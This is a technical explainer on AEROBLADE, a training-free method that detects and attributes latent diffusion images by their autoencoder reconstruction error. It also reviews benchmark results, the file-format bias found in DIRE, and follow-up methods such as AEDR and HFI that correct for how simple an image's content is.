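# AEROBLADE: detecting latent diffusion images by autoencoder reconstruction error

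## How AEROBLADE scores an image

AEROBLADE distinguishes photographs from images generated by latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. Jonas Ricker, Denis Lukovnikov and Asja Fischer of Ruhr University Bochum introduced it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. The method passes an image through a generator's autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture and then restores it, and measures how much the image changes. Generated images tend to change less than photographs. In the original tests, a threshold on the amount of change separated the two almost perfectly, without any training.

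### Where the autoencoder comes in

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. During training, a network learns to predict random noise that developers have added to pictures in small steps. Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) puts the training of the strongest pixel-based models at 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, much of which went into detail too fine for anyone to notice.

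Their remedy was to train in two stages. They first train an autoencoder. Its encoder E turns an image x into a much smaller array of numbers, z = E(x), called the latent representation, and its decoder D turns z back into an image. In Stable Diffusion each side shrinks by a factor of 8, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. The training rewards reconstructions that look close to the original, and a second network penalizes patches that look unrealistic, which prevents blur. They then train the diffusion model, which works entirely on the small arrays.

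Every latent diffusion model therefore finishes an image the same way, with one pass through the decoder that turns the denoised latent array into pixels. An ordinary photograph does not go through this step. Developers can also train an autoencoder once and reuse it for many generators, as the makers of Stable Diffusion did for versions 1.1 and 1.5, so a test built on one autoencoder can cover all the generators that share it.

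### Why a detector without training

Most detectors are classifiers that need many training examples. Those compared with AEROBLADE were trained on 80,000 to 720,000 images. Classifiers also tend to miss images from generators that were absent from their training data. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022), an earlier study from the Bochum group, tested a classifier trained on generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. The classifier detected an average of 26.34% of diffusion images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. More recent detectors have the same problem. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of scientific figures, one detector trained on figures from the Nano Banana generator scored 97.57% on that generator and 28.40% on figures from GPT. AEROBLADE needs no generated examples, and extending it to a new generator means adding another autoencoder.

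### The calculation

Take an image x and an autoencoder i with encoder Eᵢ and decoder Dᵢ. The reconstruction error is

Δᵢ(x) = d(x, Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x)))

where d is some distance between two images. Since nobody knows in advance which generator made an image, AEROBLADE computes this error for a whole set of autoencoders and uses the smallest, the minimum reconstruction error:

Δmin(x) = minᵢ Δᵢ(x)

In practice the procedure runs as follows.

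1. Encode x with the first autoencoder.
2. Decode the result back into an image.
3. Measure the distance between x and that image.
4. Repeat with each of the other autoencoders.
5. Keep the smallest distance.
6. Compare it with a threshold. An image below the threshold counts as generated, an image above it as real.

By default, the code that Ricker and colleagues released uses the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky 2.1. It prints distances but does not classify images, so the user has to choose a threshold. It also saves the distances as negative numbers, so the result from the autoencoder with the smallest distance is labeled "max".

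Suppose, using invented numbers, that an image has a reconstruction error of 0.031 with the Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder, 0.009 with Stable Diffusion 2's and 0.026 with Kandinsky's, and that the threshold is 0.015. The minimum, 0.009, is below the threshold, so AEROBLADE classifies the image as generated, and Stable Diffusion 2 is the likely source. If AEROBLADE used the average of the three errors, 0.022, it would classify the image as real.

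Raising the threshold would not fully fix the problem with averaging. An autoencoder that was not used to generate an image tends to give it a higher error, closer to a photograph's, so averaging obscures the matching autoencoder's low error. With ten autoencoders, that error would make up only a tenth of the average's weight. Taking the minimum preserves it, provided that the matching autoencoder reconstructs the image best, which is the assumption behind the formula. However, each added autoencoder gives a photograph another chance at a low error, so photographs' scores can fall but never rise as the set grows.

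### LPIPS, the distance between two images

The mean squared error is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look, although it is the obvious choice for d. It averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give blurring as the standard example, because people notice it at once but it changes the pixel values only slightly.

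Their alternative, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares the two images inside a neural network. The network is an ordinary image classifier, trained to recognize what a picture shows. Each of its layers produces a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some visual pattern is present at each position. Two images that look alike should produce similar maps. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments, mostly on which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, and used them to learn how much weight each map deserves. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) gives the formula in a compact form:

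LPIPS(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · MSE(xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ)

Here i indexes the layers and j indexes the feature maps within a layer, xᵢⱼ and yᵢⱼ are the normalized maps of the two images, and wᵢⱼ is the learned nonnegative weight.

AEROBLADE mainly uses LPIPS with the classifier VGG16, summed over five layers. The early layers respond to small neighbourhoods of pixels, and so to fine texture and edges, while the later layers respond to larger regions. Ricker and colleagues tested both the full sum and the five single-layer distances, LPIPS1 to LPIPS5.

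### Measures of detection

A detector of this kind returns a number for each image, and setting the threshold to miss fewer fakes also causes more false alarms. Researchers use several measures to summarize this tradeoff.

Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of flagged images that are generated, and recall, the share of generated images that the detector flags. Loosening the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A perfect detector has an AP of 1. Random guessing gives about 0.5 when the two classes are equally large, as in the AEROBLADE tests, which used 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each generator.

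AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image ranks as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen real one. Random scoring gives 0.5 regardless of the proportion of generated images, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank real images as more likely to be generated.

The true positive rate at 5% false positives is closer to actual use than AP. It is the share of generated images a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of real images. For AEROBLADE, that threshold is the error below which 5% of real images fall. A detector can have a fairly high AP and still do poorly on this measure. One of the trained classifiers compared with AEROBLADE had an AP of 0.835 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but caught only 41.6% of its images at 5% false positives.

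### Which distance works best

Ricker and colleagues ran the detector with seven distances, each time taking the minimum over the three autoencoders. They used LPIPS with three different classifiers, mean squared error, two versions of SSIM (an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure), and DISTS, which also uses a network's feature maps. The table shows the AP for four of the seven generators.

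| Distance | Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, VGG16 | 0.959 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| LPIPS, SqueezeNet | 0.848 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 0.755 | 0.904 | 0.960 | 0.953 |
| DISTS | 0.866 | 0.962 | 0.928 | 0.991 |
| Multiscale SSIM | 0.842 | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.977 |
| SSIM | 0.808 | 0.924 | 0.981 | 0.957 |
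| Mean squared error | 0.534 | 0.792 | 0.882 | 0.863 |

Most of the distances do well on Midjourney images. Stable Diffusion 1.1 is harder, and the method works there only with a suitable distance. Squared error is barely better than chance, and even within LPIPS, changing the classifier can lower performance by up to 0.2.

A later audit also found that VGG16 worked better overall than AlexNet on different data. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, used a Stable Diffusion autoencoder to score 800 real images and 700 generated ones, 100 from each of seven generators. Replacing AlexNet with VGG16 raised the overall AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825 on images resized to 512 pixels, and from 0.735 to 0.785 on images at native resolution. At native resolution, however, VGG16 did worse than AlexNet on BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, with 0.528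 against 0.605.

Within VGG16, the second layer did best. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the five layers individually had APs of 0.882, 0.979, 0.969, 0.926 and 0.867, from first to last, while the sum of all five reached 0.959. Ricker and colleagues interpret the decline towards the later layers as a sign that the autoencoder fails to restore fine detail in real images. Their histograms fit this interpretation. In the later layers, the errors shrink for real images and grow for generated ones until the two overlap. The first layer captures even finer detail but does worse than the second because its errors are low for both kinds of image. They chose the second layer using the same images on which they reported results, which probably inflates the figures a little. The choice makes little difference, since the second layer's lead over the full sum is about 0.02 at most.

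### Why generated images come back nearly unchanged

Ricker and colleagues offer a geometric intuition for why the autoencoder reproduces generated images more accurately than photographs. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, while Stable Diffusion's latent array for it has only 16,384. The decoder can therefore produce only a small fraction of all possible images, which form a curved surface, or manifold, within a much larger space. A generated image lies on this surface because the decoder produced it, so the autoencoder can return it almost exactly. A photograph generally lies off the surface, so the autoencoder moves it to a nearby point on the surface. The reconstruction error is the distance between the photograph and that point.

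Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reconstruction-based AI-generated Image Detection*, tried to turn this into a theorem. Call the surface M, let x* be the point on M closest to an image x, and let ε = x − x* be the gap between them. They assume that:

- encoder and decoder are smooth functions, and encoding exactly undoes decoding, so that E(D(z)) = z;
- the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of how each pixel responds to a small change in each latent number, has full rank, which means that no direction in latent space is redundant;
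- the surface does not fold or cross itself locally.

For an image on M, the error then goes to zero. For an image off M, they state the lower bound

‖x − D(E(x))‖ ≥ √(1 + κ⁻²) · ‖ε‖ + O(‖ε‖²)

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length and κ measures how unevenly the decoder stretches different latent directions. The last term is a correction that becomes negligible when x is close to M. The outline of the proof replaces both networks with their linear approximations near x*. The error then comes to roughly ε minus a second vector. Since ε stands at right angles to the surface and the second vector lies along it, the two cannot cancel.

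That argument supports a bound of ‖ε‖, but not the larger factor in front of it. In a toy case, suppose an "image" is a point (a, b) in the plane, the decoder is D(z) = (z, 0) and the encoder is E(a, b) = a. All the assumptions hold and κ is 1, so the error for a small b should be at least about 1.41 times |b|, but it is exactly |b|. The bound of ‖ε‖ still holds because the reconstruction always lies on M, so it cannot be closer to x than the closest point of M is. This bound applies at any distance from the surface and is enough to support the intuition about photographs.

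The claim about generated images is more open to doubt because it depends on E(D(z)) = z. Autoencoders are trained to reproduce real images after encoding and then decoding them. Jiang and colleagues say the equality follows naturally from this training, but the training doesn't force the encoder to recover the exact latent array behind a generated image. Saving the image also rounds its pixel values. In practice, generated images have small but nonzero errors, and the theorem doesn't bound their size.

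The theorem also leaves open how far photographs lie from the surface. If a photograph is simple enough to lie very close to M, the bound permits an error as low as that of a generated image, and Jiang and colleagues name simple structures and regular textures as cases where the method fails. The theorem doesn't account for the choice of distance either. It concerns Euclidean distance between pixels, which amounts to squared error, the worst performer in the table above. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) found a likely reason, which is that pixel error largely measures how smooth a picture is. When Pandey blurred real photographs, a score based on pixel error ranked them as more generated than the unblurred originals, with an AUROC of 0.98.

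Other accounts of reconstruction error start from the diffusion process. In *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a reconstruction as a projection onto the set of images that a model can generate, plus a random disturbance. The error for a generated image comes only from the disturbance, while the error for a photograph also includes its distance from the set. They predict that the gap between the two errors will close as generators improve. AEROBLADE runs no diffusion steps, so its relevant set is everything the decoder can produce. A better diffusion model with the same autoencoder would not change that set, and only a more faithful autoencoder would bring it closer to photographs.

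The best evidence for the geometric picture comes from swapping decoders. Pandey measured how far an autoencoder moves an image, using the vision network DINOv3 instead of LPIPS. His score compares the image with its reconstruction using one vector per layer, which summarizes the whole image. With the original Stable Diffusion 1 decoder, the score detected 99% of images from version 1.4 at a 5% false positive rate. With a fine-tuned copy of that decoder and the same encoder, it detected 26%. With two releases of the Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder, whose weights differ only slightly, it detected 100% and 7% of the same images. So the trace belongs to one particular decoder, which fits the intuition, but neither the intuition nor the bound explains why such small changes matter so much.

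Other results are hard to explain this way. GLIDE is a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and has no autoencoder, so its images should be no more likely than photographs to lie on Stable Diffusion's surface. Yet when Zhou and Wang saved all images at the same JPEG quality and scored them using VGG16, GLIDE's were the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.980, against 0.798 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Part of the shortfall for Stable Diffusion may come from their autoencoder, which had the fine-tuned decoder instead of the original, but that doesn't explain GLIDE's high score. Something other than a decoder's trace must be lowering the error of GLIDE's images. One candidate is simplicity, since plain, smooth pictures reconstruct well whatever their source.

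## The original tests on Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and Midjourney

If simple images reconstruct well whether they are real or generated, a fair test needs real and generated images with similar content. Ricker and colleagues used such images for four of the seven generators they tested.

### The images and autoencoders

The 1,000 real images came from LAION-5B, a large collection of links to pictures on the web. Ricker and colleagues chose them from a subset with high scores for visual quality. They kept pictures whose shorter side had at least 512 pixels and whose total size was at most 768 by 768 pixels, then took a 512 by 512 crop from the centre. They avoided resizing because it could have distorted the results.

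The tests also used 1,000 images from each of seven generators. Four are open models: Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1, and Kandinsky 2.1. For these, the researchers ran each real image through CLIP Interrogator, which searches for a prompt to fit a given picture, and generated a 512 by 512 image from that prompt, so a photograph of a harbour would be paired with a generated harbour.

The other three are versions 4, 5 and 5.1 of Midjourney, a commercial service. Its models are proprietary, so Ricker and colleagues could not extract matching prompts. They instead used images from Midjourney's public Discord server, all 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. These images differ from the real ones in subject and size, which makes a good score on them harder to interpret.

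The three autoencoders came from Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky 2.1. Kandinsky's is quantized, meaning it replaces each piece of the latent array with the nearest entry from a fixed list. According to Pandey, the two Stable Diffusion autoencoders share an encoder, and version 2's decoder is a fine-tuned copy of version 1's.

### Detection with the right and the wrong autoencoder

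Using the second LPIPS layer and the minimum reconstruction error across the three autoencoders, AEROBLADE reached a mean AP of 0.992. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected from 96.3% of images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 99.9% for Kandinsky 2.1. The table gives the AP for each autoencoder alone and for the minimum.

| Generator | Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder | Kandinsky 2.1 autoencoder | Minimum |
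|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.992 | 0.716 | 0.543 | 0.979 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.991 | 0.722 | 0.552 | 0.978 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.623 | 0.994 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Midjourney 4 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.999 |
| Midjourney 5 | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.882 | 0.997 |
| Midjourney 5.1 | 0.924 | 0.997 | 0.858 | 0.996 |

AEROBLADE can become much less accurate when it uses the wrong autoencoder. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 images, the AP falls from 0.992 to 0.716 with Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder, even though only the decoder is different. With Kandinsky's autoencoder, detection is little better than guessing.

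Taking the minimum error across the autoencoders avoids most of this loss without requiring knowledge of the generator. The score is at most 0.013 lower than with the best single autoencoder. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the drop comes entirely from the photographs, because version 1's autoencoder had the smallest error on all 1,000 generated images.

Some of the separation, however, does not depend on a matching decoder. Either Stable Diffusion autoencoder detects Kandinsky's images with an AP of about 0.88, even though their prompts and size match those of the real images.

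### What the Midjourney result suggests

The method detected Midjourney's images almost perfectly, even though Midjourney's autoencoder is not public. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder gave the smallest of the three reconstruction errors for 99.9%, 99.7% and 99.5% of the images from Midjourney versions 4, 5 and 5.1. Ricker and colleagues take this as a strong indication that Midjourney's autoencoder is similar to Stable Diffusion 2's.

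That is plausible, but the test compared only three autoencoders, and one of them must have the lowest error on any image. The attribution results cover only generated images, so they don't show which autoencoder usually reconstructs photographs best. If Stable Diffusion 2's is the best of the three at reconstructing unfamiliar pictures, it would also have the lowest error on Midjourney's images. The other two autoencoders also separated Midjourney's images from the real ones fairly well, which could partly reflect differences in subject and size between the two sets.

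Pandey ran a better test, comparing Midjourney 5 images with real photographs of exactly the same size, using eight autoencoders and the DINOv3 score described earlier. At a 5% false positive rate, Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder detected 91.0% of the Midjourney images, and the next best autoencoder detected 63.5%. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder was also the best match for 81.5% of the Midjourney images. For images that Stable Diffusion 2 had made, its autoencoder detected 95.0% and was the best match for 94.5%.

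So the difference in size cannot explain the match. But on another set of Midjourney images, all saved as JPEG first, the lead nearly disappeared. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder detected 59% of them, while an unrelated autoencoder called DC-AE detected 50%. DC-AE was also the best match for more images than any other autoencoder. Pandey draws no conclusion about Midjourney's design.

The results make it likely that these Midjourney versions used a decoder close to Stable Diffusion 2's, but they give no information about the diffusion model that produced the latent arrays. Stable Diffusion 2's decoder can also be downloaded separately and used in place of the original decoder in Stable Diffusion 1.

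Ricker and colleagues suggest that a company could publish its autoencoder so that others can detect its images, while keeping the more valuable diffusion model private.

### Naming the source of an image

The autoencoder with the smallest error also indicates where an image came from, a task called attribution. With the second LPIPS layer, the smallest error identified the correct autoencoder for all 4,000 images from the open models. Later layers were less accurate. With the fifth, Ricker and colleagues correctly attributed only 83.5% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 77.2% from version 1.5, and misattributed nearly all the rest to Stable Diffusion 2.

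This kind of attribution identifies an autoencoder, so it cannot tell apart models that share one, such as Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5. *DNA* (2026), a two-stage attribution method, uses reconstruction error only in its first stage, which identifies a family of models.

The error can also help show which part of an image is generated. Ricker and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to replace rectangular areas of real photographs, then mapped the error across each picture instead of averaging it. The replaced areas had visibly lower errors, especially where the picture was detailed. The researchers presented examples but did not measure how accurately the maps locate the edits.

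A later attribution method reconstructs each image twice. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AEDR*, encode and decode an image x to get x*, then put x* through the same autoencoder to get x**. Their score starts from the ratio of the two errors:

t = MSE(x, x*) / MSE(x*, x**)

If x came from a generator with this autoencoder, it has already been through the decoder once, so both passes change it by similar amounts and t is close to 1. For any other image, the first pass makes a large change and the second a much smaller one, so t is well above 1. Detailed images tend to have large errors on both passes, and dividing the first error by the second removes much of that effect.

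Some influence of content remains, because plain pictures tend to have a ratio near 1 whatever their source. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply t by a measure of uniformity:

H = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(i, j) / (1 + |i − j|)

Here P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with grey levels i and j, out of 32 levels. H equals 1 for a uniform picture and is lower for a busy one, so multiplying by H lowers the scores of busy pictures relative to plain ones. The threshold comes from 500 images known to be from the target model, so the method needs generated examples even though it trains no classifier.

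Wang and colleagues presented AEDR at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Across eight models, it distinguished a model's own images from those of other models with an average accuracy of 95.1%, and from real images with 96.9%. Two older methods, RONAN and LatentTracer, reached 50.3% and 70.4% on the first task. Both are slow because they search step by step for an input that makes the generator reproduce the image. LatentTracer took 13 to 163 seconds per image, while AEDR took 0.06 to 1.25 seconds.

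Wang and colleagues did not compare AEDR with AEROBLADE, so which is better at attribution can't be judged from these figures. AEDR also measures distance with squared error, whereas AEROBLADE uses LPIPS. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AEDR's accuracy was 99.4% with squared error and 90.7% with LPIPS. Squared error may work for AEDR because the ratio cancels much of the effect of image content, which makes squared error unreliable when it is used directly as a score.

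AEDR was weakest on Kandinsky 2.1, with 82.9% overall, against 93.1% for LatentTracer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to quantization, because rounding to the nearest list entry adds its own error. *MGI* (2026) adopts the double-reconstruction ratio and uses the rounding error as an extra signal, because a generator's own images tend to have less of it. Neither the ratio nor the rounding error separates models that share an autoencoder. Wang and colleagues did not compare Stable Diffusion 2 base with 2.1, which share one.

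### Comparison with other detectors

Ricker and colleagues ran five other detectors on the same images:

- Corvi and colleagues trained a classifier on images that included output from the original latent diffusion model.
- Ojha and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions.
- Gragnaniello and colleagues designed their classifier for generative adversarial networks.
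- DIRE reconstructs an image with a full diffusion model and trains a classifier on the pixel differences.
- SeDID compares individual denoising steps. Ricker and colleagues used its training-free version.

The ranges in the table run from the worst generator to the best.

| Detector | Training images | AP | True positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi and colleagues | 400,000 | 1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |
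| Ojha and colleagues | 720,000 | 0.682–0.895 | 0.205–0.596 |
| Gragnaniello and colleagues | 720,000 | 0.526–0.715 | 0.043–0.163 |
| DIRE | 80,000 | 0.457–0.513 | 0.000 |
| SeDID | none | 0.376–0.783 | 0.005–0.308 |
| AEROBLADE | none | 0.978–0.999 | 0.963–0.999 |

The best trained classifier was almost perfect, even on Midjourney and Kandinsky, and AEROBLADE did not beat it. AEROBLADE easily beat SeDID, the only other training-free method in the comparison. Ricker and colleagues had to implement SeDID themselves because no code was public, but they gave it an advantage by supplying the matching diffusion model wherever one was available.

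### How file formats misled DIRE

DIRE's poor result was surprising because its developers had reported that it generalized well to Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the new test, it classified almost every image as generated, including the real ones. Ricker and colleagues looked for the cause in DIRE's published code and data.

DIRE turns an image into noise, denoises it and saves the difference between the original and the result as a picture. A classifier then learns from these difference pictures. The code gave each one the same file extension as its source image. The real images were JPEGs, so their difference pictures were saved as JPEGs at quality 95, while those of the generated images were saved as PNGs. JPEG discards some fine detail and leaves faint traces in the pixels, while PNG stores every pixel exactly. The classifier could therefore succeed by recognizing the traces of JPEG compression.

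Ricker and colleagues first ran DIRE's classifiers on the developers' own test files. Accuracy ranged from 0.996 to 1.000 across five combinations of classifier and test set. They then converted the generated images' difference pictures to JPEG at quality 95, the format already used for the real images' difference pictures. Accuracy fell to between 0.500 and 0.502, and the classifiers labeled nearly every picture as real.

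Their second experiment used 1,000 difference pictures, all from generated images. They labelled half of them "real". With everything in PNG, accuracy was about 0.5, as expected with arbitrary labels. After they converted the falsely labelled half to JPEG, accuracy rose to between 0.997 and 0.999.

In the original comparison, DIRE also classified real images as generated when their difference pictures were uncompressed, so the format determined its classification of both real and generated images. This counts against the objection that JPEG compression had erased a genuine trace of generation.

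This flaw is an example of file-format bias, a common problem in which real and generated test images have been compressed differently and a detector can separate them by compression alone. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six datasets in which the real images are all or mostly JPEGs and the generated ones are PNGs. One of these datasets comes from an earlier study by the Bochum group.

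Grommelt and colleagues also showed the effect on a classifier trained on GenImage, a large benchmark with this bias. The classifier recognized 80.5% of real, never-compressed face photographs as real. After JPEG compression, this rose to 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Since the photographs were real, the increase cannot have come from compression erasing traces of generation.

### Whether AEROBLADE's own data had the same flaw

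AEROBLADE's data avoid DIRE's exact mistake but probably contain a milder form of it. The download command that Ricker and colleagues published crops the real images and saves them as PNGs. Saving as PNG doesn't undo earlier compression, and LAION images are typically JPEGs. The Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky images came directly from the models, and neither the paper nor the published commands include a step that applies matching JPEG compression to them.

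Such a difference could make the method look more accurate than it is if autoencoders reproduce JPEG traces badly, since that would raise the error of real images only. Pandey saw this effect on GenImage with his own score. On the original files, Kandinsky's autoencoder seemed to detect 90% to 97% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, although these three generators share a different, unrelated autoencoder. After he saved every image as JPEG, it detected 16% to 25%.

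In the original AEROBLADE tests, Kandinsky's autoencoder had an AP of only 0.543 on Stable Diffusion 1.1, whereas a strong compression bias should have made those images easy to reconstruct with every autoencoder. When Zhou and Wang saved all their GenImage images as JPEG at quality 95, the AUROC of their AEROBLADE-style score rose only from 0.825 to 0.835. File format therefore probably explains little of the original result, though neither finding tests this directly.

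A direct test would use real images that had never been compressed. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports no significant difference between another detector's results on compressed and uncompressed real images.

### Altered images and deeper reconstructions

Images on the web have often been processed, so Ricker and colleagues repeated the test on altered copies of 250 real and 250 generated images. They used JPEG compression at qualities from 90 down to 50, blur, random noise, and crops that kept as little as half of each side and were then enlarged. AEROBLADE did better than the classifiers of Ojha and Gragnaniello in most settings. The classifier by Corvi and colleagues was more robust, but its training had included altered images.

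The second LPIPS layer worked best on clean images, but not always on altered ones. The fourth was much less affected by the alterations, possibly because it responds to larger areas and depends less on fine detail. Ricker and colleagues also plotted results with the best layer for each alteration, but acknowledged that choosing the layer afterwards gives the method an unfair advantage. All these results are in AP, which doesn't measure whether a threshold chosen on clean images would still work on compressed ones.

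The last experiment tested whether a reconstruction should include the diffusion model as well as the autoencoder. Ricker and colleagues encoded each image, added noise by running the denoising process backwards for some number of its 50 steps, denoised it again and decoded the result. They did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, using each model's own networks. An automatic caption of the image guided the denoising.

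Adding one or two denoising steps to the reconstruction made almost no difference to the AP. More steps lowered it noticeably, especially with the later LPIPS layers, probably because running the denoising process backwards is only approximate, so extra steps also change generated images. The full 50 steps give the kind of reconstruction DIRE uses. Deeper reconstructions also take more computation and require the weights of the denoising network, which a company is less likely to publish than its autoencoder.

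## Why simple images mislead the score, and how later methods correct it

AEROBLADE's score depends on what a picture shows as well as where it came from. A clear sky is easier to reconstruct than a crowd, so a photograph of a clear sky can have a lower error than a generated picture of a crowd.

### Complexity and reconstruction error

Ricker and colleagues noticed this during their tests. To examine it, they cut each image into overlapping squares of 128 by 128 pixels, moving 64 pixels at a time, which gives 49 squares for a 512 by 512 image. For each square, they computed the minimum reconstruction error and estimated complexity from the file size after JPEG compression at quality 50. JPEG uses few bytes for a uniform area and many for dense texture, so file size is a rough measure of detail.

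The error rose with complexity in real images, and much less so in generated ones. The two therefore differ most in detailed areas, where the autoencoder reproduces generated texture considerably better than real texture. In plain areas, such as a single-coloured wall, it reproduces both well, so the error gives little information about the source. The pattern was similar for all the generators, although Midjourney's squares were more scattered.

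This causes mistakes in both directions. A plain photograph can score as low as a generated image, so AEROBLADE may flag it as generated. Real and generated logos both have low errors, so no threshold can separate them. Ricker and colleagues acknowledge that simple generated images such as logos are harder to detect, and argue that they do less harm than complex, photorealistic ones. That is a fair reply about missed fakes, but it doesn't help someone whose genuine photograph of a plain object is flagged.

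### Error maps and repainted regions

The same property explains why error maps of partly repainted photographs reveal edits best where the scene is complex. Real detail around a repainted area has a high error, so the repainted area's low error stands out. In a plain area, the original and repainted parts both have low errors, so an edit is hard to see. Ricker and colleagues left precise localization to future work.

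Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, tested a similar map, made with Stable Diffusion 1's autoencoder, on partly edited images from five generators. They marked pixels as edited by applying a threshold to the map, and measured the result by pixel F1, which combines precision and recall over pixels and is 100% for a perfect result. The map scored between 13.6% (Flux.1) and 22.1% (Stable Diffusion 2.1). Their own trained method, which uses the map as one of its inputs, scored between 29.2% and 49.3%. It scored about 11 points lower without the map, so the map contains useful information.

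These figures probably understate what AEROBLADE's maps can do. Lee and colleagues measured plain pixel differences instead of LPIPS, and they say their test doesn't reproduce AEROBLADE. They also describe applying their thresholding procedure "directly" to the map. That procedure marks high values as edited, but repainted areas should have low errors. If they did not invert the map first, the procedure marked the wrong areas as edited.

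Lee and colleagues also point out a more basic difficulty, which is that an editing program may encode and decode the whole picture even when the user changes only one part. The decoder can then leave traces outside the edited area, so a map of those traces would no longer show where the edit was.

### Plain backgrounds in real photographs

Choi, Park and colleagues at LG AI Research studied how plain content affects whole images in *HFI* (2024). They took 1,000 photographs of jack-o'-lanterns from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and generated jack-o'-lanterns with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky. The photographs and the Kandinsky images tended to have plain backgrounds. Reconstruction error from Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder poorly separated the photographs from Stable Diffusion 2's images, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's own images from Kandinsky's.

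The first of these failures is weak evidence about backgrounds, because Stable Diffusion 2 has a different decoder and AEROBLADE already does worse with the wrong autoencoder. The confusion with Kandinsky is more informative. In a separate test with 540 images per model, even with the correct autoencoder for Stable Diffusion 1.5, AEROBLADE separated that model's images from Kandinsky's with an AP of only 0.815.

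That result is compatible with the perfect attribution in the original tests because the two tests compare different things. Ricker and colleagues ran several autoencoders on the same image and checked which had the smallest error, so the comparison could not favour plain images over busy ones. Choi and colleagues ran one autoencoder on different images, so differences in content affected the result. The same happens when a detector compares images with a fixed threshold.

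*A Debiased Reconstruction-based Framework for Training-Free Detection of AI-Generated Images*, a later paper by Choi, Lee and colleagues, tested the effect of the background more directly. They used a segmentation model to replace the backgrounds of 1,100 real jack-o'-lantern photographs with black. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4's own autoencoder to compare the reconstruction errors of these photographs with those of 1,100 images generated by that model. The errors were similar, and they call this background bias.

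The background matters so much because LPIPS averages the error over the whole image. As an invented example, suppose the pumpkin in a photograph has an average error of 0.030 and fills a fifth of the frame. If the black background has almost no error, the whole photograph scores about 0.006, although the autoencoder reproduces the pumpkin as badly as before. Solid black is an extreme case, so the experiment shows that a background can hide a photograph's error, but not how often ordinary backgrounds do.

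The HFI paper also gives the most extreme cases from a standard benchmark, again with the correct autoencoder. The ten real images with the lowest errors had simple backgrounds and an average error of 0.003, while the ten Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with the highest errors averaged 0.029. Any threshold high enough to flag those ten generated images would also flag the ten real ones. Such cases must be uncommon, since AEROBLADE's AP on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the same paper was 0.983.

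### HFI: subtracting the error of a blurred copy

HFI, short for high-frequency influence, tries to measure only the part of the error that depends on fine detail. Write Δ(x) for the reconstruction error of an image x, and B(x) for a slightly blurred copy. The difference x − B(x) is the fine detail that blurring removes. Choi and colleagues define their score as the slope of the error in the direction of that detail:

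⟨∇Δ(x), x − B(x)⟩

Here ∇Δ(x) is the gradient, which gives the change in error for a small change in each pixel, and the brackets denote a dot product. The gradient is awkward to compute, because a change in x alters both the image and its reconstruction. For a small blur, however, a first-order approximation gives

Δ(B(x)) ≈ Δ(x) − ⟨∇Δ(x), x − B(x)⟩

and rearranging it gives the formula that they use:

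HFI(x) = Δ(x) − Δ(B(x))

A plain background looks almost the same after blurring, so it adds about the same amount to both errors, and these contributions largely cancel. As in AEROBLADE, a low score indicates a generated image, and with several autoencoders HFI uses the lowest score.

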